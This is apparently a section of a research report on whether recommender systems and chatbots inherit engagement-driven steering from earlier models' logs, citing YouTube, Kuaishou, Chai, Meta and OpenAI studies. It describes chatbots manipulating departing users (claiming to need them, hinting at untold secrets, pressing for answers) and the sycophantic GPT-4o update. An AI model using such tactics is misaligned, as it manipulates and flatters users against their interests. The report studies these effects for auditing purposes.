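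In their experiment on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues trained models on fixed logs and measured the effect on people. Training Llama models to imitate the most persuasive conversations barely changed how persuasive the models were, but it raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered that share by 2.2 points. GPT-4o was used in the earlier round that supplied the conversations, so the Llama models may have become more accurate by copying a stronger model. If so, which model wrote the conversations affected accuracy more than how they were selected.

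## Evidence from recommenders in use

Users can react only to the items a recommender shows them. The next model is trained on those reactions, and the items it shows determine what the model after it can learn. Companies have worked on this feedback loop for years, mainly because it makes recommendations worse. Their published results contain a good deal of evidence about how an old system's choices carry over to a new one, but much less about whether the old system's influence on people also carries over.

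### How an old system's choices come back

At eBay, each ranking policy decides which listings buyers see, and the next policy trains on logs of those buyers' clicks and purchases. *Representation Curriculum* (Ebrahimzadeh, Baharlouei and Bagherjeiran, 2026) explains why this favors established listings. Listings that earlier policies showed frequently have long records of clicks and sales. These records predict future sales well, so a new model relies on them and learns less about the listings themselves, such as how well they match the search. A new listing has no record, so it may stay near the bottom of the results however good it is.

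Their remedy first trains the model on the listings' content, then adds records of clicks and sales, with a penalty for drifting from what it learned in the first stage. In a live test on sponsored search results, new listings got more exposure and sold faster, while overall business measures stayed about the same.

Exposure bias is the distortion that earlier recommendations cause in later feedback. It depends on an item's competitors as well as on how often the item appears. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) gives an example in which a standard choice model predicts that a user will pick the better of two items 88.1% of the time. Adding a third item of middling appeal lowers the figure to 66.5%, although the user likes the better item as much as before. A recommender that learned only from choices would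 therefore underrate an item that the old system had usually shown alongside strong competitors. Correcting for this requires knowing how people choose, which Krause and Oosterhuis also estimate from the data. On synthetic data, their method was less affected by exposure bias than existing choice models.

Spotify provides recent evidence from a live service. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) point out that because the old recommender matched tracks to listeners, a feature of a track can act as a proxy for a feature of its audience. If the old recommender played acoustic tracks mostly to patient people, who rarely skip anything, a new model may learn that acoustic tracks don't get skipped. Felekis and colleagues added a penalty on information about the listener and the session in the model's internal representation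 of a track. The model still receives that information separately.

On logged data, the penalized ranker did about as well as the production ranker. In a test with millions of users, it raised track streams by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and it cut skips by 0.61%. The production ranker had therefore probably learned associations that earlier policies had put into the logs and that did not hold for the wider range of tracks it had to rank. Removing those associations increased listening, so what the ranker had inherited in this way made it worse at keeping people listening.

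A new model can also exaggerate an older model's tendency to favor certain items. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to recommend Amazon products, first by imitating customers' histories and then by reinforcement learning. The reward was a score from a separate model that had learned from the same kind of histories. In one setup with beauty products, the number of different products ranked first across 15,750 test users fell from 1,317 before the reinforcement learning to 837 afterwards. With sports products, it fell from 840 to 169. Random rewards left both numbers almost unchanged, so the extra training alone did not cause the drops.

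The scoring model itself ranked 3,407 different beauty products first. The language model's loss of variety came largely from products' average scores across all users. When Li and colleagues used only these averages as the reward, the language model ranked 32 different products first, compared with 1,830 when they subtracted the averages from the reward. The language model had learned which products the scoring model favored in general and lost much of the tailoring to individual users. Accuracy on beauty products barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this loss.

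### Repeated items and repeated influence

These studies measure the items a system shows, which are not enough to tell whether it steers users. An old feed might hook people on celebrity quarrels in March, and its successor might do the same in June with different celebrities, repeating the influence without repeating any items. Two music feeds might both rank the same hit first without changing anyone's taste. A feed could also cover its whole catalogue evenly and still show each user the items in an order that builds a habit.

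*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) distinguishes the loop in which a model retrains on reactions to its own output from the loop in which users change their preferences in response to recommendations. The review concentrates on the retraining loop. Of the 347 papers the reviewers screened, 24 tested a remedy over several rounds of retraining or in a live experiment.

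Just over half of those 24 studies measured only performance, for example by click rates. A remedy could raise clicks by showing users neglected items or by strengthening a habit, and click rates can't distinguish these effects. To detect influence, researchers would have to track how the same users' choices change over time and compare them with a comparison group.

### YouTube's correction

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-documented attempt to stop a new recommender from copying its predecessors. The new recommender was one of many models that propose videos for YouTube's home page and for the panel beside each video. It learned by reinforcement learning from the logs of several earlier recommenders, and its reward added up user activity over 4 to 10 hours.

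Suppose the old system showed video A 90% of the time and video B 10%, and that each showing of A earns a reward of 1 and each showing of B earns 2. In 100 records, A has collected a total reward of 90 and B 20. A learner that simply weights each record by its reward ends up showing A with probability 90/110, or 82%. It shows B more often than the old system did, but it still shows A most of the time, even though B earns more per showing.

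If the new system samples from its probabilities and the company keeps retraining it this way, the odds of B double each time, and B overtakes A after the fourth round. If the system always shows the video with the highest probability, B disappears from the logs after the first round and the mistake becomes permanent.

The correction, called importance weighting, also multiplies each record by

q(a | x) / π(a | x),

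where q is the new policy and π the logging policy. If the new policy currently gives each video a probability of 0.5, records of A get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and records of B get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The totals are now 50 for A and 100 for B, in proportion to what a single showing earns. Training therefore pushes toward B, and it continues to do so until the new policy always picks B.

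Chen and colleagues' first simulation has ten items, where item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 earns 2, and so on. The old policy shows the worst items most often, with item 1 appearing about 18% of the time and item 10 about 2%. Without the correction, the learner picks items 5 and 6 most often, about 14% of the time each, and picks the best item less than 5% of the time. With the correction, it always picks the best item. The simulated items have no effect on the user, so the simulation tests only whether the learner can overcome the bias in the old policy's choices.

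Many recommenders had contributed to YouTube's logs, and some of them did not randomize, so Chen and colleagues could not look up the probabilities with which the old systems had chosen videos. They had to train part of their network to predict those choices so that the new recommender could depart from them.

In a live test, the corrected model drew a much larger share of its proposals from videos that the uncorrected model rarely proposed, and the share from outside the top ranks nearly tripled. Watch time did not change significantly, but the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%. A further adjustment accounted for YouTube showing several videos at once. It stops raising a video's probability once the video is likely to make the list, which leaves room for other good ones. The adjustment increased watch time by 0.85% and slightly reduced the number of videos viewed.

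*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains cannot be added together, because each improved model became the baseline for the next test. The tests also lasted only days, and Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the new proposals changed what viewers wanted.

### What the correction leaves in place

The weight that YouTube used is one part of a longer expression. The exact weight for a record is

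[d_q(x) / d_π(x)] · [q(a | x) / π(a | x)] · [the product of the same ratios for all later recommendations],

where d_q(x) and d_π(x) are how often the new and old policies bring users into state x. Chen and colleagues kept only the middle factor, because the full product varies so wildly that it can swamp what the learner is trying to estimate.

Only the first factor accounts for users whom the old system has changed. Without it, the learner is trained as if its users will always be like those in the logs. The correction removes the advantage that items gained from being shown often, but not the tastes that the old system created. This is why the student of the steering source in the toy world still showed everyone bait.

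According to a result that Chen and colleagues cite, the error from dropping the other factors has an upper limit that shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one. The approximation is therefore least trustworthy when the new policy abandons the old one's steering.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) restores some of the missing factors. Its music recommender keeps the ratios for the current recommendation and several later ones. The estimated total reward per session was higher than with the single ratio, and the recommender also beat models trained only to predict the next track. Both results are estimates from logged data and a model of user feedback, and no listeners took part. To limit noise, Matveev and colleagues leave out the ratios for earlier recommendations, which would account for how the listener reached the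 current state.

Restoring every factor would not make the student harmless. Even with unlimited ten-step sessions from the toy world's steering source, a learner that maximizes engagement would relearn that bait gets the most engagement. With realistic amounts of data, it could not even compare bait fairly with useful content. About 35% of the source's sessions contain only bait, while one in ten billion contains only useful content, and that session would get a weight of ten billion.

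Practical systems therefore cap the weights, which limits how far they can depart from the old choices. YouTube's cap was about 20. Raising it to about 148 reduced watch time by 0.52%, possibly because the model was fitting a few rare videos that had received high rewards by luck.

Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring*, criticize ordinary reweighting for treating each interaction separately, although earlier recommendations may influence what a user does next. Their method estimates the chance of seeing an item using time and the user's history. This gives a better account of what people saw, but it does not estimate what they would have come to like under another recommender.

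Some engineers prefer to stay close to the old system deliberately. Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, replace the ratios with a rule whose ideal result is

q(a | x) ∝ π(a | x) · exp(r(x, a) / β),

where r is the expected reward and β sets how closely the new policy follows the old one. In the two-video case, β = 1 leaves A with a probability of 77%, while β = 0.2 gives B 94%. Liang and Vlassis argue that gradual improvement suits recommenders because the previous policy is usually decent and companies retrain often. If "decent" means good at holding attention, the rule also preserves whatever steering contributed to that. An operator could see from β how closely the new policy follows the old one, but not which of the old habits are worth keeping.

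### Training toward return visits and watch time

Corrections are meant to make a model less like the system that produced its training logs. Other recommenders imitate the logs but also take a target as input, so an operator can request choices associated with high engagement. The theory of return conditioning implies that such a model multiplies the old system's probability for each choice by how strongly that choice was associated with the requested result.

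*Sequential Recommendation for Optimizing Both Immediate Feedback and Long-term Retention* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision transformer, a network that reads a history of situations, actions and returns and predicts the next action. Each step is one day for one user, and the action is the list of items recommended that day. The network receives two returns, the sum of click rates from that day onward and a total of how frequently the user comes back. A separate part of the network weights the two returns according to the user's characteristics. On three real-world data sets, the system outperformed existing methods on both clicks and retention.

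This is very close to the case in the report's opening question, except that return visits have become an input. If the old feed brought people back by hooking them, a request for frequent returns selects examples of that, along with whatever the feed showed people who would have come back anyway. Tests on recorded data cannot easily separate the two kinds of examples.

Because good examples are scarce, some researchers have created their own. In *Future-Conditioned Recommendations with Multi-Objective Controllable Decision Transformer*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a model that accepts targets for future ratings and variety. They create histories with high ratings by reordering the items a user has already rated, with the highest-rated first.

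Rearranging reactions assumes that they do not depend on what came before. In the toy world, bait earns a reward of 1.5 from a hooked user but only 0.2 from a new one. Moving a hooked user's record to the start of a session would make a taste that the old system created look like one the user already had. A model trained on such histories would learn that bait earns 1.5 from new users too, and would open with bait even if it optimized only the first step's reward.

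### A watch-time target in production

*CRM* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a conditioned model that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses to select candidate videos for a service with over 400 million users. During training, the model predicts the next video in a user's history, given how long the user watched that video. In use, it receives a desired watch time instead and finds videos to match.

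Suppose, for example, that 80% of the videos in the relevant logs are short clips and 20% are longer videos, and that 5% of the clips and 40% of the longer videos held the user for about a minute. If the operator asks for a minute of viewing, the odds of a clip against a longer video are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The share of longer videos rises from 20% to 67%, although nothing about the user has changed.

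Kuaishou's results are consistent with this. The company tried two targets, the average and the maximum of the user's watch time over the last 32 videos. Targeting the average increased views, likes and comments but barely affected total watch time. Targeting the maximum increased watch time but tended to recommend longer videos, and could reduce views and interactions. The production system picks one target at random for each request. In live tests, watch time rose by 0.372% in the main app and 0.457% in a lighter version, and total time in the apps rose by a little under 0.2%.

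So a numerical target can change what a deployed imitator recommends and how long people watch. Although the network's inputs include sums of watch time over several videos, the target for the final prediction covers only the next video. The live results could come entirely from recommending longer videos and matching videos to viewers better, without any change in people's habits.

Influence could still enter through the way the system sets its target. If the feed gets someone to watch an unusually long video, that person's maximum goes up, and the system may target similarly long viewing until 32 more videos have passed. Each success could raise the next target. Tracking individual users' targets over several weeks would show whether this happens, but the published figures cover only daily patterns and overall averages.

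### An audit of return conditioning

An auditor without access to a live system might test a conditioned recommender by varying the requested return and seeing how its predictions change. *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* (Wang, 2026) examines what such a test can establish. Wang trained decision transformers on film ratings from MovieLens and anime ratings from MyAnimeList. The model reads a user's last 20 interactions, each with a return token giving the sum of the ratings over the next 20 interactions, and predicts the genre of the next title.

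For MovieLens, Wang compared a low request, equivalent to an average rating of about 2.4 stars, with a high one, equivalent to about 4.4 stars. The table shows how much the predicted share of crime films rose from the low request to the high one, depending on how many of the latest return tokens Wang replaced with the request.

| Return tokens replaced | Rise in the crime share, in percentage points |
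|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 19.9 |
| 15 | 22.7 |
| 20 | 23.6 |
| 20, after training on shuffled returns | 2.1 |

Replacing all 20 tokens makes the model look highly controllable, but it also creates a false history in which every past interaction led to the same total, because each token describes what followed one interaction. Replacing only the latest token is closer to what an operator could do when making one decision, and it had little effect. However, neighboring totals share most of their ratings, so the new token conflicts with the other 19, which still reflect the original future. The weak response therefore does not prove that returns have no effect on the model's output.

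For the model in the last row, Wang shuffled the returns within each user's training history. This kept the user's overall level of ratings but broke the link between each return and its point in the history. The effect largely disappeared, so a difference in taste between generous and harsh raters probably does not explain most of it.

There was no sign that a higher request led to higher ratings. When Wang replaced the latest token, the average rating rose by only 0.004 stars in cases where the model had predicted the right genre. This check can use only titles that people rated, and Wang did not apply it to the 20-token change. Giving the model real returns improved its accuracy by just 0.14 percentage points over a version without them.

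On MyAnimeList, the predicted share of dramas changed by no more than 0.03 points on average, whether Wang replaced one token or all 20. The largest change in any genre was about 0.26 points. That data set has no timestamps, so the order of each user's history is uncertain. Wang also picked the crime genre after exploring the data, so the exact size of the MovieLens effect matters less than the contrast between the table's rows.

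The audit does not show what happens when a decision transformer is run in the usual way, where the operator sets a target total reward at the start and subtracts each reward as it arrives. It also cannot test inheritance, because its logs record what people rated, not what a known system showed them. The lesson for auditors is to distrust a large response that requires rewriting the whole history. Kuaishou's live tests provide better evidence of control, because real people responded to the videos recommended under each target.

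### Data that could test inheritance

Better logs are available in KuaiRand, a public data set from Kuaishou's app in which the company inserted randomly chosen videos into people's ordinary feeds. Felekis and colleagues used its users and videos to test their method, but they generated the clicks artificially and added a misleading feature. When they randomized that feature, an ordinary model's chance of ranking a clicked video above an unclicked one fell from 72.5% to 69.1%. With their penalty, it stayed at about 72%. The experiment shows that their method can remove a known false association, but it provides no evidence about real viewers' habits.

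The real reactions would permit a more relevant test. Because some videos were shown at random, researchers could estimate which kinds raise or lower engagement over the following hours and days, compared with other random videos. They could then train one student on the ordinary recommendations and another on an equal number of random ones. If the first student showed a stronger preference than the second for videos that raise later engagement, and the videos' immediate appeal didn't fully explain the difference, it would have inherited choices that increase longer-term engagement.

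This would still not prove inherited steering. Both students would learn from people whom Kuaishou's recommender had already influenced, and one random video among many can have only a small effect. If someone lingers on a random video of a quarrel, the ordinary feed may then show more quarrels, so the measured effect would come partly from the video and partly from the feed's response.

RL4RS, a dataset from the game company NetEase, allows a different comparison because it contains logs from before and after the company deployed a recommender trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers could train the same kind of clone on each set of logs and give both clones identical user histories. Differences in their recommendations would show what each had learned from its logs. But the catalogue, season and users may also have changed between the two periods, and a recommender trained by reinforcement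 learning does not necessarily steer users. To find out whether the clones influence people differently, researchers would need to test them on new users or a trustworthy simulation of users.

Yambda-5B, the music data set that Matveev and colleagues used, marks whether a listener received a track as a recommendation or looked for it. Researchers can therefore check whether people later look for the kind of music that the system had recommended. If they do, that would be better evidence of altered taste than another click on a recommendation, though the system may have detected an interest that was already growing.

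A company can go further, because it controls both the recommender that produces the logs and the model trained on them. YouTube's test of the value of random exploration had much of the structure such an experiment needs. It divided users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%. The 90% group and one 5% group received the most likely videos from a model trained on those two groups' logs. The other 5% group received recommendations with some randomness, from a model trained on its own logs and those of the 90% group. Both models therefore had equal amounts of data, and only about a twentieth of it came from different groups. The model with the more varied logs increased watch time by 0.07%.

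That result measures the value of variety, not inherited steering, because both models pursued the same reward and they also chose videos differently in use. To separate inheritance from relearning, the company would need to train one student on logs from a recommender tuned for return visits and another on logs from a recommender that picks at random from a set of acceptable videos. It could then follow each student's newly registered users for months, including what they search for on their own.

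## Evidence from chatbots in use

A chatbot has inherited steering only if a company tuned an earlier chatbot for engagement, the earlier chatbot used influence tactics in its conversations, and the later chatbot uses those tactics because it was trained on those conversations. Company papers and outside audits provide good evidence of engagement tuning, influence tactics and training on conversations, but the evidence for each comes mostly from different products. It is much less clear whether such training has passed on a tactic.

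### Tuning for long conversations and return visits

Chai runs an app where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tuned the chatbots. A language model with 6 billion parameters drafted four replies to each message, a smaller reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring reply.

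The researchers trained the reward model on millions of logged replies, which they labeled by what the user did next. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply instead of asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The table compares the chatbot using each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
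|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected increased return visits more, so much of the rise may reflect better replies. With more training data and different settings, the reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

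A polite answer to "I have to go" usually ends the conversation, so the label for continued conversation marks it as a failure, while marking any answer that draws one more message as a success. Training a reward model on this label pushes it toward favoring replies that delay the user, even though the model's horizon is only a message or two.

Chai has also used return visits to compare whole models. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes giving each model its own random group of new users and measuring what fraction came back on each later day.

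*CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta tuned the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Week-long live tests measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and, among those who did, how much they used them (depth). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

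Meta's training loss covered only one reply ahead, and the main reward was based on trained annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. But the developers also used the live tests to choose between training methods. As in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, this selection could favor effects that appeared later than the loss covered.

### Replies to users who say goodbye

The best evidence of influence tactics comes from companion apps. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

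The researchers found manipulation in 59% of the answers from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. They found none in the answers from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

The researchers then tested most of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat with a companion built on GPT-4, each participant said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once.

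| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative answers in the apps | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Hints at something still to tell | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |

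All five tactics kept people chatting longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The hint kept them by making them curious, and several of the other replies drew angry responses. In a sample of participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. The tactics may therefore prolong conversations but lose users later. If so, a company that optimizes conversation length has more reason to use them than one that optimizes return visits. The experiments measured only a minute or two of extra conversation, which is evidence of influence but not of a change in preferences or habits.

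The audit offers only weak support for the obvious suspicion that engagement tuning causes these tactics. Chai's tuning for conversation length is unusually well documented, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five that used the tactics. The audit came about two years after Chai's paper, so the app may have been running quite different models. One would also expect systems finely tuned to keep people talking after a goodbye to favor the most effective tactic, but it was far from the most common. The experiment tested only one wording of each tactic, though.

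Other engagement signals can have the opposite effect. Training on users' heart reactions made Han and colleagues' chatbot say goodbye more often.

Evidence from general-purpose chatbots covers longer periods but is less informative about training. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 people who used such chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal matters without noticing. Participants described constant validation and little encouragement to stop. Vecchione and colleagues blame engagement optimization, but interviews with users cannot show how developers trained the models.

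### From conversations to training data

Training on users' conversations is now normal. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appear to train on chats by default. Stanford (2025) reported that only some let users opt out. According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Anthropic was the last major provider to adopt the practice, in September 2025.

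A policy that allows training on chats does not specify what the next model learns from them. Developers might train it to imitate the old chatbot's replies (behavior cloning), have a model write new replies using the old conversations as context, or train it only on users' reactions.

In a 2023 paper, Irvine and colleagues described plans to alternately retrain Chai's language model and its reward model on recent conversations. The paper presents this loop as future work and does not establish that Chai built it. If 5% of the language model's drafts to departing users contained a tactic to delay them, and the reward model always scored those drafts highest, then choosing among four drafts per message would expose 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of departing users to the tactic. A new language model that imitated the replies users saw would use the tactic in 18.5% of its drafts, and choosing among four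 of those would expose 56% of departing users to it.

Logs can also reach other developers. Irvine and colleagues say they publicly released 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot's reply and labeled with how many more messages the user sent. Anyone with the data could use that number as the requested total in return conditioning to train a chatbot to produce the kind of reply that users followed with many more messages.

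WildChat, the public dataset that *WildReward* used to train a reward model, is less suited to passing on tactics that take weeks to work. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that the dataset averages only 2.5 turns per user. A model could learn flattery from exchanges that short, but it could hardly learn how to bring someone back over several weeks.

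Meta's paper gives the clearest account of how old conversations enter a new model's training. The developers took recent conversations between users and the deployed characters, had candidate models write a new reply to each, and trained the next version on replies that scored well. The old model's earlier replies stayed in the context, where the new model could pick up their style.

The developers concluded that a model can inherit and amplify habits from the conversation history. In one reinforcement learning run, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 steps, although the developers had removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored. The reward model might still have favored cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis, so a second run on histories without emojis would have been a better test. In later work, they removed overused phrases such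 as "OMG" from both the supervised examples and the conversation histories, and the phrases then appeared 60% less often in live use. This result fits their explanation but does not separate the effects of the two kinds of data.

Meta also ran a live test that resembles the comparison needed to detect inheritance. Starting from the same checkpoint, it trained one model on conversations with the latest version of the characters and another on conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the latest conversations scored 10.6% higher on depth and 1.6% higher on breadth, so the choice of logs affected how engaging the trained model became.

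However, both sets of logs came from models that Meta had tuned for engagement. Meta attributes the gain to training on situations close to those the new model would face. This explanation doesn't require the new model to have inherited any tactics. Counting the manipulative replies from the two student models would have made the test much more informative.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

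The GPT-4o update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

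OpenAI's account is good evidence that a deployed chatbot can become more sycophantic after training that includes users' reactions, but it fits relearning better than inheritance. OpenAI describes the previous version as more balanced, so copying its replies would not explain the increase. If users reward agreement from any chatbot, ratings of a completely different model could have had the same effect. OpenAI does not compare versions trained with and without the ratings, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

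Copying from earlier models could have played some part. OpenAI says its supervised training uses ideal responses written by people or by existing models, so a new model can learn an earlier model's habits directly. Tracing a habit back to an earlier model would require knowing which models wrote the responses and what their training rewarded.

The decision to release the update also favored sycophancy. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. OpenAI's live tests track ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A company that keeps releasing the versions users prefer will select for flattery if users prefer flattery, whatever data it trains on.

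### Other ways to arrive at the same tactic

Two chatbots can share a tactic even if neither learned it from the other's logs. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) traces manipulative behavior in chatbots to choices about data, training, fine-tuning and interfaces. The paper defines this behavior by its effect on users because developers' intent is often unclear.

Human writing is one possible common source. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned Chai's language model on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. Fictional characters often beg each other to stay, so a model trained on novels might do the same when a user says goodbye. Preference training is another possible source. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and annotators elsewhere might favor the same tactics. The experiments with simulated users showed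 that a model can learn manipulation from ratings alone.

System prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot, can produce or suppress a tactic without any retraining. OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy before it had finished withdrawing the update. For *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used different prompts to build two chatbots on GPT-4.1, one that went along with users' mistaken beliefs and one that corrected them. Of the 24 people who tried both, 71% noticed no difference in sycophancy. Companion apps also give their chatbots character descriptions, so a possessive reply to a user's goodbye might come from the character rather than from the model's training.

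*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested prompts on a larger scale, with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in three countries. The model manipulated people when instructed to, and it changed some of their beliefs and behavior. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much people changed. An audit that counts these tactics in a later model's replies therefore could not establish how strongly that model influences its users.

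The user's own history can have a similar effect. Jain and colleagues had 38 people use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, and each person sent 90 queries on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this history, and had another model judge whether each answer found any fault with the user.

A short profile of the user, like those that chatbots keep in memory, raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the profile made no significant difference, but the full conversation history raised agreement by 25%. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1. None of the models was trained further, so the increases came entirely from their context.

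Part of the increase may be unrelated to the particular user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after invented conversations that did not involve the participants. The full histories also contained GPT-4.1 Mini's replies, which the other models may have imitated, much as Meta's model seems to have picked up emojis. When a company replaces its chatbot in the middle of a long conversation, the new model could continue the old one's flattery because the old replies are still in the conversation. Retraining the new model on cleaner data would not remove them.

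OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse in ChatGPT, but it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Before attributing sycophancy to training, an auditor should therefore test the model with an empty memory in a new conversation, then restore the history and measure the difference.

### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can already count tactics in a chatbot's replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did. To find out where the tactics came from, they would need several things from the company:

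- What the earlier chatbot's training rewarded, and which measures of engagement decided whether a version was released, including the period those measures covered.
- How its conversations entered the later model's training: as replies to imitate, as context or as ratings. The company would also have to give the amount of each and describe its filters, including any based on persona vectors.
- The model version, system prompt and stored memory behind each logged reply, and whether a reward model had picked it from several drafts. Without these records, a habit of the language model looks the same as an instruction from the company.
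- Copies of the later model from before and after it trained on the conversations.

Comparing the copies from before and after that stage of training would show whether a tactic became more common. To show that the earlier chatbot's tuning was responsible, the company would also have to train a second copy on the same number of conversations with a chatbot not tuned for engagement.

Conversations are private, and ethics rules prevented De Freitas and colleagues from sharing even the transcripts of their experiments. An outside evaluator could instead run the comparison inside the company and publish only the rates. If one model used delaying tactics on 13.5% of departing users, as Chai's app did, and the other on 20%, a little over 500 simulated goodbyes to each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. To find out whether either model changes people's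 habits, the evaluator would have to follow real users for weeks.
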